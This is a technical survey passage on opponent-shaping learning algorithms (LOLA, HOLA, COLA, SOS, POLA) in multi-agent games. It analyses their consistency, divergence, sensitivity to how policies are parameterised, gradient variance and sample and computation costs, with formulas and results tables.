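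Without shaping, a learner can also solve directly for the limit of the recursion. In the Tandem game, setting hⁿ⁺¹ equal to hⁿ gives an update of 2α(1 − s)/(1 + 2α), which exists at every positive α and is zero exactly on the equilibrium line. Competitive gradient descent, which Schäfer and Anandkumar proposed in 2019, does this in general by inverting a matrix of mixed second derivatives. They claimed that a series expansion of their method would recover higher-order LOLA, making the method LOLA's infinite-order limit. Willi and colleagues prove that the expansion recovers higher-order LookAhead instead. In their experiments on the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), competitive gradient descent ended in mutual defection, as expected of a method without a shaping term.

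### COLA: solving for the consistent pair directly

Willi and colleagues apply the same idea to learners that do shape each other. They first show that if the updates in the HOLA recursion converge as n grows, and their derivatives with respect to the other player's parameters converge too, the limiting pair of updates is consistent. Each learner then models its opponent correctly, so another level of reasoning would not change either update.

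A consistent pair can exist even when the recursion never converges to it. In the Tandem game at α = 1, suppose both players use the update u = 1 − s/2. Player 1 then expects the sum to become 1 + s/2, so its loss is (1 + s/2)² − 2x, and one gradient step gives 1 − s/2 again. But any small error in u doubles at the next order, so the recursion moves away from this pair even if it starts close to it.

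Consistent LOLA, or COLA, looks for such a pair without climbing through the orders. It represents the two update rules as neural networks, f₁ and f₂, which take both players' parameters as input and output a change to one player's parameters. COLA then trains the networks to make

‖f₁ + α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)]‖ and ‖f₂ + α∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)]‖

as small as possible at randomly chosen points. If both are zero everywhere, the pair is consistent. Once the networks are trained, the players use them to update their policies in the game itself.

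COLA needs no derivatives beyond the second. Calculating the consistency loss requires differentiating L₁ and f₂ once with respect to θ₁, and training the networks requires differentiating the result once more with respect to their weights. However, the players have to train the networks before they start learning the game. For the polynomial games, which have only two parameters, Willi and colleagues used a single layer of eight units and 120,000 training steps. For games with probabilities, they used three layers of 16 units and drew each log-odds parameter between −7 and 7, which covers nearly the whole range of probabilities.

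In the Tandem game, COLA's consistency loss was below 10⁻¹² at every rate tested, including α = 1. Where HOLA converges, the two methods give almost the same update. The cosine similarity between COLA's update and the one labelled HOLA6, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.99 at α = 0.1 and 0.08 at α = 0.5.

### Consistency in games with probabilities

The next two games have non-quadratic losses, so HOLA's higher derivatives do not vanish. Matching pennies here is the one-round version, with one log-odds parameter per player. The table gives the consistency losses that Willi and colleagues report.

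| Game | α | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 4 | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 10 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Matching pennies | 5 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chicken | 1 | 2,429 | 3,892 | 46,637 | 0.01 |
| Chicken | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Chicken | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 |

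Both games have a threshold, as the quadratic games do. The threshold is between 1 and 5 in matching pennies, where a player can win or lose only 1 point, and between 0.01 and 0.05 in Chicken, where each player loses 100 points in a crash. Above the threshold, COLA is far more consistent than HOLA. Well below it, HOLA is more accurate because its error keeps shrinking with each order, while COLA's error depends on how well the networks have learned.

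In the middle row for Chicken, the loss at order 2 is a fifth of the loss at order 1, but it then nearly triples by order 4. An improvement at the first extra order is therefore poor evidence that the recursion will converge, which matters to anyone who picks an order by trial.

Consistency also seems to help learning at high look-ahead rates. In matching pennies at α = 10, more consistent update rules tended to have less variable losses during training. In the Ultimatum game, player 1 offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and player 2 can reject an unfair offer, leaving both with nothing. COLA was the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split at a high look-ahead rate, while every method ended with the unfair split at a low rate.

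COLA does less well in the IPD, where each player has five parameters. At α = 1 its consistency loss was 1.06, much lower than order-4 HOLA's 381 but far from zero. At α = 0.03 it was 0.16, against 9 × 10⁻⁸ for HOLA, so the networks had not learned a consistent solution that the recursion finds easily. Willi and colleagues leave finding more consistent solutions in this game to future work.

The IPD results also show the limits of lowering α to prevent divergence. At α = 0.03, HOLA's updates are almost perfectly consistent, but HOLA learners defect, as do learners using every other method tested. At α = 1, HOLA diverges, while COLA learns a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat and comes close to the best total payoff. The published comparison includes only these two rates, so there may be a range between them where HOLA both converges and cooperates. But lowering α until the recursion converges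 does not guarantee cooperation, because it also shrinks the shaping term.

### Which consistent pair, and whether there is one

Solving the consistency equations directly relies on the uncertain assumptions that a solution exists and that any solution is acceptable. Willi and colleagues leave open whether consistent pairs exist in general games, so a high consistency loss, as in the IPD, could mean either that training failed to find an exact solution or that none exists.

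When solutions do exist, there may be several. At α = 1 the Tandem game has a second consistent pair, in which both players use −2(1 + s) instead of 1 − s/2. This pair also satisfies the equations exactly. When both players use 1 − s/2, the sum reaches 2 after one update and stays there, but when both use −2(1 + s), the sum stays constant only if it is exactly −1, and otherwise its distance from −1 triples at every update.

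The consistency loss is zero for both pairs, so minimizing it does not determine which one COLA learns. In practice, COLA still learned similar updates in five separate runs of both the Tandem game and matching pennies, with cosine similarities of 0.97 or higher. Its Tandem players converged at α = 1, so it presumably learned the first pair, but the method does not guarantee that choice in a larger game.

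*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also aims at consistent mutual prediction, but through Bayesian inference instead of a recursion over gradient steps. Its agents treat themselves as part of the environment and predict their own actions together with what they will observe. They predict one another consistently if their beliefs have a "grain of truth", meaning the beliefs give nonzero probability to how everyone actually behaves. The approach depends on this condition much as COLA depends on the existence of a solution.

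### Convergence to the wrong point

Even when the recursion converges, the players may not reach an equilibrium of the game. Letcher found this in 2018 with the Humility game, which is similar to Tandem. Its losses are (x + y)²/2 − 10x and (x + y)²/2 − 10y, and its symmetric equilibrium is x = y = 5, where both losses are 0. At α = 0.05, LOLA learners that start from equal numbers settle at x = y = 5.28, where both losses are about 3.

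The shaping term pushes two LOLA learners past the equilibrium at x = y = 5, where neither can gain by changing its own number but each would gain if the other lowered its number. Each learner raises its own number because it predicts that a naive opponent would respond by lowering theirs. Both do this and end up worse off, which Letcher calls "arrogant" behaviour.

Order-2 learners expect a LOLA opponent, but this does little to restrain them. They settle at 5.23, with losses of about 2.4. Continuing the calculation to infinite order gives about 5.24, slightly further from the equilibrium. The recursion converges here, but almost all of the error remains.

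Letcher suggests two causes of this divergence. First, a learner of any order wrongly assumes that an opponent of the same order is one order lower. Second, it assumes that the opponent will respond to its change within the same step, but a real opponent can respond only at the next step. If the first mistake were the only cause, consistent learners would not diverge.

Willi and colleagues show that consistent updates can fail to preserve equilibria. In the Tandem game at α = 1, neither of the two consistent pairs described above preserves any equilibrium point. At any positive α, no pair of linear consistent updates preserves more than one point of the equilibrium line. With the pair that HOLA approaches at low rates, the sum settles at (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2 instead of 1. If the players have equal numbers, each has a loss of 2α instead of 0. At α = 0.1 that is 0.2, compared with about 0.41 for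 LOLA learners, so modelling the opponent correctly reduces the loss in this case but does not eliminate it. The assumption of an immediate response is the more likely cause of the remaining loss, because it is built into the consistency equations.

A variant that Letcher considers supports this explanation. A "soft" order-2 learner predicts its opponent's LOLA step but treats it as a fixed number, so it no longer expects an immediate response to its own change. In the Humility game, these learners settle at about 4.99, where both have a small negative loss, a better result than at the equilibrium. Letcher also proves more generally that if the relevant mixed second derivatives are invertible and soft order-2 learners move away from an equilibrium, their first step lowers both losses when α is small enough. The proof doesn't establish where the learners end up after that step.

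### LOLA against second-order LOLA

A player might still gain from reasoning one level deeper than its opponent, even if two equally deep reasoners do not. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues tested this in the IPD with exact derivatives and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Player 1 against player 2 | Player 1's return | Player 2's return |
|---|---|---|
| Naive against LOLA | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| Naive against order 2 | −1.46 | −1.46 |
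| LOLA against LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA against order 2 | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Against a LOLA learner, a player got −1.04 per round with LOLA and −1.17 with order 2. The opponent's return also fell, from −1.04 to −1.14. Against a naive learner, order 2 again did worse than LOLA, with −1.46 instead of −1.28, because an order-2 learner wrongly assumes that its naive opponent is using LOLA.

The first result is harder to explain, because an order-2 learner facing LOLA makes the right assumption about its opponent, and its exact derivatives rule out sampling noise. A possible reason is that the learner optimises its return after one predicted step, while the published figures measure what the players earn after many steps. Predicting the opponent's next step accurately need not improve long-run play.

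Foerster and colleagues asked whether LOLA would start an arms race, with each player adding another order to exploit the other. They found no incentive to do so in this game, but they do not claim to prove that LOLA is the best gradient-based rule. Their evidence is limited because they report no spread for these averages, used one learning rate, and did not pair two order-2 learners. The 2017 update leaves out the response to the predicted step, so it differs from the HOLA recursion that Willi and colleagues analyse.

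## Step size, policy parameters and long look-aheads

Training can also fail when both learners stay at reasoning order 1. Each LOLA update is well defined, and its derivatives may be exact, but repeated updates can move the players away from an equilibrium. The outcome can also depend on the policy's parameterization or on how many opponent steps the learner looks ahead.

### When LOLA overshoots

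The game with losses xy and −xy, which Willi and colleagues call the Hamiltonian game, shows how too large a step makes LOLA diverge. Player 1's LOLA gradient is y + 2αx, the sum of the three parts given earlier, and player 2's is −x + 2αy. If both also use α as their own learning rate, the updates are

x → (1 − 2α²)x − αy

y → (1 − 2α²)y + αx.

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel. Each update therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium at the origin by

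(1 − 2α²)² + α² = 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴.

The α² on the left comes from the players circling the origin, which pushes them outwards. The factor 1 − 2α² pulls them inwards, but above α = 0.71 it is negative and carries them past the origin. Above α = √3/2, or about 0.87, each update leaves them further from the origin, and training diverges. Convergence is fastest at about α = 0.61, where each update multiplies the squared distance by 0.44.

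Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) both diverge in this game whenever α is above 1, unless the players start at the origin. SOS, which Letcher and colleagues proposed in 2018, multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1 and lowers p as the learners approach a fixed point. The bound of 1 covers every value of p, so it is looser than the exact threshold for LOLA, where p is always 1. It is also consistent with the convergence guarantee for SOS, which requires a small enough α.

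By contrast, any linear pair of consistent updates converges in this game at every positive α. For player 1 the consistent update is

−α(y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²),

which is the LOLA update divided by 1 + 2α². Consistent learners thus move in the same direction as LOLA learners but take shorter steps, and the difference grows with α. The table shows the factor by which one update multiplies the squared distance.

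| α | Naive | LookAhead | LOLA | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 5 | 13 | 53 | 0.06 |

LOLA training converges at α = 0.8, even though the recursion over reasoning orders diverges in this game when α is above 0.71. A value of α can therefore be safe for training at order 1 but too high for adding further orders.

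Willi and colleagues found a similar pattern in one-round matching pennies. At α = 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at lower values of α.

### The conflict between small and large rates

Lowering α prevents overshooting but also weakens shaping. Letcher points out that when a learner uses α as both its learning rate and its look-ahead rate, the change from its own gradient is proportional to α, while the change from the shaping term is proportional to α². Reducing α from 1 to 0.03 therefore makes the shaping term about 33 times weaker relative to the learner's own gradient. Training for longer does not restore the balance, because every extra update also includes the learner's own gradient. This probably explains the universal defection at α = 0.03 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD).

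LOLA performs well in the IPD at α = 1, where HOLA diverges. Letcher ran 300 pairs of learners for 500 updates each, with exact gradients. LOLA learners matched tit-for-tat 80.3% of the time and had an average loss of 1.09 per round, compared with 24.2% and 1.93 for LookAhead. Constant defection scores 20% on this measure, because it agrees with tit-for-tat in one of the five situations. SOS did about as well as LOLA, with 78.9% and 1.06. However, the same rate makes LOLA diverge in the Hamiltonian game.

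A learner can avoid part of the conflict by using one rate, α, for the look-ahead and another, β, for its own updates. Letcher suggests setting α to about 1 when the true learning rates are very small. In the Hamiltonian game, LOLA converges if β is below 4α/(1 + 4α²), which is 0.8 at α = 1. Reducing β shrinks the whole update without weakening the shaping term relative to the player's own gradient.

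However, a smaller β does not change where the learners settle. It scales every part of the update equally, so the points where the update is zero depend only on α. In the Tandem game, where the players' numbers add up to 1 at every equilibrium, exact LOLA learners with a small enough β settle at a sum of

(1 − 2α + 4α²)/(1 − 2α)².

This gives 1.3 at α = 0.1, 4.8 at α = 0.3 and 21 at α = 0.4. At α = 0.5 the formula has no finite value, and both players raise their numbers forever. At α = 1 the sum is 3, provided β is below ½. If the players' numbers are equal, each player's loss is then 6 instead of 0. In this game, a smaller step makes the players converge instead of diverge, but they converge to a bad outcome.

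### Why the result depends on the policy's parameters

The effect of even a carefully chosen look-ahead rate depends on which parameters represent the opponent's policy. Suppose a programmer writes the opponent's log-odds of cooperating, ℓ, as 3φ. The same policies are available, but the derivative with respect to φ is three times the derivative with respect to ℓ, and each change in φ moves ℓ three times as far. A predicted gradient step on φ therefore moves ℓ nine times as far as a step on ℓ at the same rate.

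For a LOLA learner, this is equivalent to multiplying α by 9. If both players' numbers in the Tandem game were written this way, a nominal α of 0.1 would act like 0.9. With a small enough β, the learners would settle at a sum of 3.8 instead of 1.3.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, by Zhao and colleagues, identifies sensitivity to how the policy is parameterised as one reason LOLA often fails with neural networks. When a policy has several parameters, expressing the same policy in different parameters can change the direction of the update as well as its size. Two networks with the same architecture and initial behaviour, but different weights, behaved quite differently after a single LOLA update.

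Zhao and colleagues tested the effect on learning in the IPD with one-round memory. They compared three ways of writing the policy:

- A table gives each of the five situations its own log-odds parameter.
- A transformed table has one parameter that raises the log-odds of cooperation in one situation and lowers them by twice as much in the other four.
- A neural network takes the previous moves as input.

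The transformation is invertible, so the transformed table can represent every policy that the ordinary one can. The next table gives the probability of cooperation after training, averaged over 20 runs. The first letter of each pair is the learner's previous move and the second is its opponent's, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The POLA results are for outer POLA, a version of the method that Zhao and colleagues propose.

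| Method | Policy | After DD | After DC | After CD | After CC | Opening move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Table | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LOLA | Transformed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Neural network | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| POLA | Table | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| POLA | Transformed table | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
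| POLA | Neural network | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

LOLA learned tit-for-tat with the ordinary table, but with the transformed table it cooperated almost only after its opponent had exploited it. The neural-network averages may include both runs that learned to cooperate and runs that learned to defect.

All the gradients were exact, so sampling noise cannot explain these failures. Poor tuning is also unlikely to explain them, since Zhao and colleagues searched for good learning rates and report the best results they found for each method.

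The strength of the incentive to defect also matters. Zhao and colleagues varied the benefit that cooperation produces for each unit it costs, which is 1.33 in the table above. At 1.6, LOLA learners with neural networks cooperated 97% of the time after mutual cooperation. At 1.1, they did so only 3% of the time, while outer POLA learners did so close to 100% of the time.

### Measuring distance in behaviour

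POLA, or proximal LOLA, removes LOLA's dependence on how the policy is parameterised. An ordinary gradient step minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the old and new parameters. POLA instead minimises the loss itself plus a penalty on the difference in behaviour between the old and new policies.

In its ideal form, player 1 chooses the new parameters θ₁′ that minimise

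L₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) + μ₁D(θ₁, θ₁′).

It assumes that player 2 responds by choosing the θ₂′ that minimises

L₂(θ₁′, θ₂′) + μ₂D(θ₂, θ₂′).

Here D measures how differently two policies act, and μ₁ and μ₂ control how strongly each player avoids large changes. Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over situations. Player 2's choice depends on θ₁′, so player 1 still accounts for its influence on player 2.

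Every term in these two problems depends only on how the policies behave. So if each problem has a unique solution, expressing the same initial behaviour with different parameters does not change the resulting behaviour. LOLA is the special case that replaces both losses with linear approximations and measures distance between parameters.

Solving both problems exactly is usually impractical. Outer POLA predicts a single ordinary gradient step for the opponent, as LOLA does, but repeats player 1's optimisation until it converges. The predicted step still depends on how the opponent's policy is parameterised, which is one reason outer POLA gave similar but not identical policies in the three versions of the IPD.

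The dependence on the *opponent's* parameters matters most when a learner builds its own model of the opponent, because it must choose how to parameterize that model. In another exact-gradient test, each learner used an ordinary table for its own policy and a different form for its opponent model. LOLA still learned reciprocity with a neural-network model, but with a transformed table it mostly defected, cooperating only 23% of the time after mutual cooperation. A version of POLA that took 100 to 200 steps to approximate the opponent's optimum learned reciprocity with all three models.

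Zhao and colleagues suggest that LOLA tolerated the neural-network model because the opponent's predicted step usually points towards defection however the model is parameterised. The learner's own step relies on second derivatives to move towards reciprocity, which they believe makes it more sensitive to the parameterisation.

### POLA with sampled games

For games without a closed-form return, Zhao and colleagues combine POLA with DiCE. POLA-DiCE takes a fixed number of inner steps on the opponent's problem and differentiates through them to take an outer step on the learner's problem. It then resets the opponent to its starting policy and repeats. With one outer step and no penalties, it reduces to LOLA-DiCE.

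"Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness" compared LOLA-DiCE and POLA-DiCE in an iterated prisoner's dilemma where policies could use the whole history of play, and in the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid. The policies were recurrent neural networks with 64 hidden units. Each batch contained 2,000 games of 50 rounds, and POLA-DiCE used two inner steps and 200 outer steps per update.

In the IPD, POLA learners almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a fixed opponent that always defected. LOLA learners sometimes learned reciprocity but often ended in constant defection. These results are averages over 10 runs. Trying eight look-ahead rates between 0.005 and 0.2 did not make LOLA more reliable.

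POLA and LOLA learners differed more in the Coin Game. POLA learners came close to the highest cooperative score, a third of a point per player per round. LOLA learners soon took coins of either colour, and their later training was highly unstable.

This conflicts with LOLA's success in the 2017 Coin Game experiment. Zhao and colleagues report that the original game code had bugs that make the 2017 results impossible to reproduce, such as always settling ties in favour of the red player. They also used a different LOLA estimator, shorter games and larger networks, so comparing the two experiments does not show how much the bugs affected the results. Still, the 2017 Coin Game result is weaker evidence for sampled LOLA than it first appears.

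A complete POLA update uses two inner batches and one outer batch, repeated 200 times, for a total of 1.2 million games, compared with 4,000 for a LOLA-DiCE update with one look-ahead step. The published comparison is fairer than these totals imply because it counts each outer step separately. Counted that way, POLA used only 1.5 times as many games, and Zhao and colleagues say that adjusting for the difference would not change their conclusions.

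The sampled experiments do not show that invariance alone caused the improvement. During its 200 outer steps, a POLA learner also keeps the opponent's starting policy fixed and stays close to its own old policy, and either could stabilise training. The exact-gradient experiments are better evidence that parameters matter, because transforming the table changed LOLA's result without changing the game or the available policies.

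POLA does not make the learners consistent either. Each still assumes that its opponent does not try to shape it, which is false when both use POLA.

### Differentiating through many opponent steps

A long look-ahead is another source of instability. As in the two-step LOLA-DiCE update, the derivative contains a product with one Jacobian for each later opponent step. Each Jacobian describes how a small change in the opponent's parameters before a step changes the parameters after it. When the update is written with losses instead of returns, each Jacobian is I − αH, where H is the second derivative of the opponent's loss with respect to its own parameters.

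If the opponent has one parameter, H is a single number, the curvature of the loss. Suppose the curvature is constant, α is 0.1, and player 1 changes the opponent's gradient by an amount m at each step. At a curvature of 1, each step multiplies earlier effects by 0.9, and the total effect on the opponent's parameter has magnitude 0.1m after one step, 0.65m after 10 and nearly m after 100. At a curvature of −1, each step multiplies earlier effects by 1.1, and the total reaches 1.6m after 10 steps and about 13,800m after 100.

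Random errors grow the same way. If each step multiplies an error by 1.1, 50 steps multiply its variance by about 14,000, so the learner would need about 14,000 times as many games for the same precision.

Opponents in simple games may not stay in such a region for long. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a naive player who starts by cooperating 99% of the time moves towards defection. If its steps are small, a tiny change in its initial log-odds of cooperating grows about 25-fold by the point where it cooperates 50% of the time. The change then shrinks as the player approaches constant defection. Sustained exponential growth requires an opponent whose learning keeps amplifying small differences, as happens in chaotic systems.

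Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured this growth in several systems that resemble long look-aheads. In Ant, a simulated walking robot, averaging over random seeds made the loss look smooth, but the variance of its gradient still grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. The growth depended on the policy. With one random initialisation, the Jacobians had many eigenvalues with magnitude above 1 and the gradients exploded. Multiplying the initial weights by 0.01 brought most eigenvalues close to 1 and kept the gradients from exploding.

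Their second system is closer to opponent shaping, because it differentiates through another learner's updates. In it, a learned optimiser (a small neural network that chooses parameter updates) trained a classifier of handwritten digits. The variance of the optimiser's gradient grew modestly at some parameter settings and exponentially at others. Metz and colleagues chose this example from 10 candidates to highlight the instability, and many other directions in parameter space gave a smooth loss. The experiment therefore shows that gradient variance can explode over long look-aheads, but not how often this happens.

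Neither these measurements nor the third set that Metz and colleagues report, from simulated packings of disks, involves two learners shaping each other. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) also finds that exact gradients explode over long calculations in chaotic physical systems. The mechanism applies to opponent shaping because the same kind of product appears in the derivative, but the growth rates from robots and physical systems do not carry over.

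Truncation, a common remedy, stops the derivative after a fixed number of steps, which removes the longest products but adds bias. When Metz and colleagues trained Ant over 400 steps, the full gradient never produced a useful policy, and truncation worked only within a narrow range of lengths. When the truncation length was too short, the robot learned to lunge forward instead of walking.

Clipping limits the size of the gradient. Lauffer and colleagues use it in Rational Policy Gradient, but none of the clipping strengths that Metz and colleagues tried worked well in Ant. *PIPPS* (2019) gives a likely reason. When the variance explodes, a sampled gradient contains almost no information about the right direction, so making it smaller does not help.

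Even when the opponent's learning converges, a longer look-ahead can at first make the derivative less accurate. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) proves that, for quadratic losses, methods that eventually converge fast first go through a phase in which the derivative's error grows. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) studies the same effect.

When player 1's parameters change how fast the opponent learns, part of the derivative's error can grow before it shrinks. If each step multiplies the opponent's distance from its optimum by 0.9, this part is proportional to k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ after k steps, so it grows almost fourfold over the first nine steps before starting to shrink. The error is measured relative to the opponent's final response, so it does not affect a learner whose objective depends only on the outcome after exactly k steps. It could matter for POLA, which uses a few inner steps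 to approximate the opponent's exact optimum.

For their sampled games, Zhao and colleagues report settings with at most four inner steps. They tried a few Coin Game settings with more steps when the learners had to model each other, but the learners didn't learn to cooperate more reliably in any of them. They suspect memory limits were the cause, because the software has to store every inner step, so they had to use smaller and therefore noisier batches.

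In a test with exact gradients and opponent models, POLA learned reciprocity while differentiating through 100 to 200 inner steps, which shows that a long look-ahead need not make gradients explode. The penalty on changes in the opponent's behaviour may have helped, because it adds positive curvature to the opponent's optimisation problem, which makes small differences more likely to shrink from one step to the next.

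## What more samples and faster computation change

Faster hardware and larger batches reduce some of these difficulties at known rates but do not affect others. The table shows how each difficulty depends on N, the number of games in a batch, and how many times more games it takes to reduce the error by a factor of ten.

| Difficulty | Dependence on N | Games for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
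| Noise in a sampled derivative | 1/√N | 100 times as many |
| Bias from using the same games for both factors of the shaping term | 1/N | 10 times |
| Bias from a noisy look-ahead step, if the return is smooth | 1/N | 10 times |
| Bias from a fixed, inaccurate critic or from λ below 1 | None | No number is enough |
| Divergence over reasoning orders | None | No number is enough |
| Overshooting, or settling at the wrong point | None | No number is enough |

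When a learner takes small steps, errors from noise cancel over many updates, so it doesn't have to remove all the noise within one batch. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds a similar tradeoff between batch size and step size in ordinary language-model training. Runs with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts followed nearly the same learning curve when the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size, though the pattern broke down at the largest batches. Bias does not cancel over updates, so the two sampling biases set a shaping learner's minimum batch size, while noise mostly determines how many games it needs in total.

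### A budget by derivative order

For the toy game where every reward is 1, the table shows how many 150-round games it takes to estimate each order of derivative with the same standard error that 4,000 games give for the first derivative. That error is about 8 without discounting and 0.7 with a discount factor of 0.96.

| Derivative order | Learner that needs it | Games, no discounting | Games, discount factor 0.96 |
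|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naive | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | LOLA | 75,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | Reasoning order 2 | 1.7 million | 220,000 |
| 4 | Reasoning order 3 | 42 million | 2.6 million |

As before, these figures assume that the score sums are independent. Accounting for their dependence roughly doubles the values in the third row and multiplies those in the fourth by 4 to 6, depending on how the derivatives are divided between the players.

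The toy game also makes the sample budget too high because it has no baseline. A good critic can reduce the number of samples needed by more than an extra derivative order increases it, as exact advantages did in the matching game. On the other hand, each player in the toy game has only one parameter and plays at random, which lowers the budget. A neural network has thousands of parameters, each with its own error, and derivatives are harder to estimate when the policy is nearly deterministic.

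The table also holds the absolute error fixed, although derivatives of different orders differ in size and are multiplied by different powers of α in the update. The growth from row to row is therefore more informative than any single entry.

### Dividing the games between batches

A LOLA-DiCE learner divides its games between a look-ahead batch, used to predict the opponent's step, and a final batch, used to estimate the learner's own gradient. Suppose a look-ahead batch of M games adds a/M to the variance of the update, and a final batch of N games adds b/N. For a fixed total number of games, the variance is lowest when M/N = √a/√b, so the noisier estimate gets more games.

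The learner estimates the mixed derivative from the look-ahead batch and multiplies it by α and ∇₂V₁. In the undiscounted toy game, a single game's estimate of the mixed derivative has a standard deviation 4.3 times that of the first derivative. If α∇₂V₁ is about 1, the look-ahead batch should be about 4.3 times as large as the final batch.

An equal split is not much worse, as it needs 1.4 times as many games for the same precision. Making the look-ahead batch a tenth the size of the final one takes about seven times as many.

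Liu and colleagues found that both batches matter in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). Their LOLA-DiCE learner needed the larger look-ahead batch described earlier, and the quality of the final gradient estimate was also crucial when they computed the opponent's step exactly. In separate tests on single learners, an accurate final gradient usually helped more than an accurate inner step. The inner step became more important as its learning rate or the number of steps increased, as the rule above predicts.

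Longer look-aheads need larger batches at every step. The bound that Liu and colleagues prove on the error in the opponent's predicted parameters is proportional to

((1 + αc)ᴷ − 1)/√M,

where K is the number of look-ahead steps, M is the number of games per step, and c limits how quickly the opponent's gradient changes with its own parameters. If αc is 0.1, going from one step to ten multiplies the bound by 16. Keeping it constant would take about 250 times as many games per step, or 2,500 times as many in total. This is a worst case, and an opponent whose learning dampens errors would need far fewer.

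Learners can reuse old games instead of playing new ones. Liu and colleagues reweighted games from earlier updates by the ratio of each action's probability under the current policies to its probability under the old ones. This improved LOLA-DiCE's returns in the IPD, whether they used the old games for the opponent's step, its derivative or both. But each game's weight is the product of these ratios over all of both players' actions, so the weights become very noisy once the policies have changed much, and Liu and colleagues had to limit how old the games could be.

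### Whether deeper reasoning multiplies the games

Nested predictions could multiply the number of games at every reasoning order if each outer sample needs its own inner samples. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* gives rates for this case. Reducing the typical error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples without nesting. With smooth functions and the best allocation of samples across levels, it takes 1,000 times as many with one level of nesting and 10,000 times as many with two.

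A shaping learner with one known opponent can avoid this penalty by sharing each prediction across a batch, as LOLA-DiCE does. An order-2 learner needs three batches:

1. It plays at the current policies to find the naive step that its opponent expects from it.
2. It plays with its own policy moved by that step, to estimate the opponent's LOLA step.
3. It returns to its own current policy and plays against the opponent's predicted one, to estimate its own gradient.

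Each additional order of reasoning adds one batch to this chain. With a fixed number of levels and smooth returns, the error still falls at the usual rate of one over the square root of the total number of games, but the higher derivatives make the constant factor much larger.

The nesting penalty returns if the learner meets a different opponent in every game and has to predict each one's step separately. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026), a statistics paper on measuring which inputs to a model matter most, traces the slower rate mainly to bias in the inner estimate. The number of inner samples must grow to reduce that bias, which leaves less of the budget for outer samples. In that problem, an estimator without this bias achieves the ordinary rate with a fixed number of inner samples. A shaping learner that corrected the bias in its predicted steps might benefit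 in the same way.

### The cost of differentiating repeatedly

Higher derivatives also take more computation per game. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the standard method, runs a calculation forwards, stores the intermediate results and then works backwards to get the gradient. *DiffSharp* (2015) says a gradient typically takes no more than 3 times as much computation as the original function, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it often takes 4 to 5 times as much.

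A second gradient has to differentiate the whole first calculation, including its backward pass, so the amount of computation multiplies with each order. If each gradient triples the computation, derivatives of orders 1 to 4 take 3, 9, 27 and 81 times as much as the function itself. At a factor of 5, the fourth derivative takes 625 times as much. *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same exponential growth, in which each backward pass doubles the length of the calculation and memory grows at the same rate.

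The software differentiates only the recorded log-probabilities of a sampled game, so nesting derivatives increases the computation needed to process each game but not to play it. Going from a first derivative to a fourth multiplies the number of games in the undiscounted budget by about 10,500. If each added derivative triples the differentiation per game, that work grows 27-fold, and total differentiation rises about 280,000-fold. Most of this increase comes from the extra games needed to offset sampling noise, so faster differentiation alone would not make high reasoning orders practical.

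In some problems, Taylor mode avoids the exponential growth by carrying a function's first several derivatives through the calculation together, as the coefficients of a polynomial. According to *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020), computing K derivatives this way takes time proportional to K² or K log K. *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) introduced a version roughly twice as fast as nested differentiation at computing Laplacians, which are sums of second derivatives.

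The savings from Taylor mode may not carry over to higher-order LOLA (HOLA). Taylor mode computes a function's derivatives along a chosen direction, and it has succeeded mainly with derivatives with respect to a network's inputs. A HOLA learner needs a full gradient with respect to its parameters, and at each level it differentiates an update that is itself a gradient with respect to the other player's parameters.

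### Memory for long look-aheads

A simple implementation of reverse-mode differentiation stores the intermediate results of every look-ahead step, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Checkpointing reduces this by storing only the parameters and optimiser state after each step and recomputing the rest. Memory use still grows with the number of steps, but it is usually much lower.

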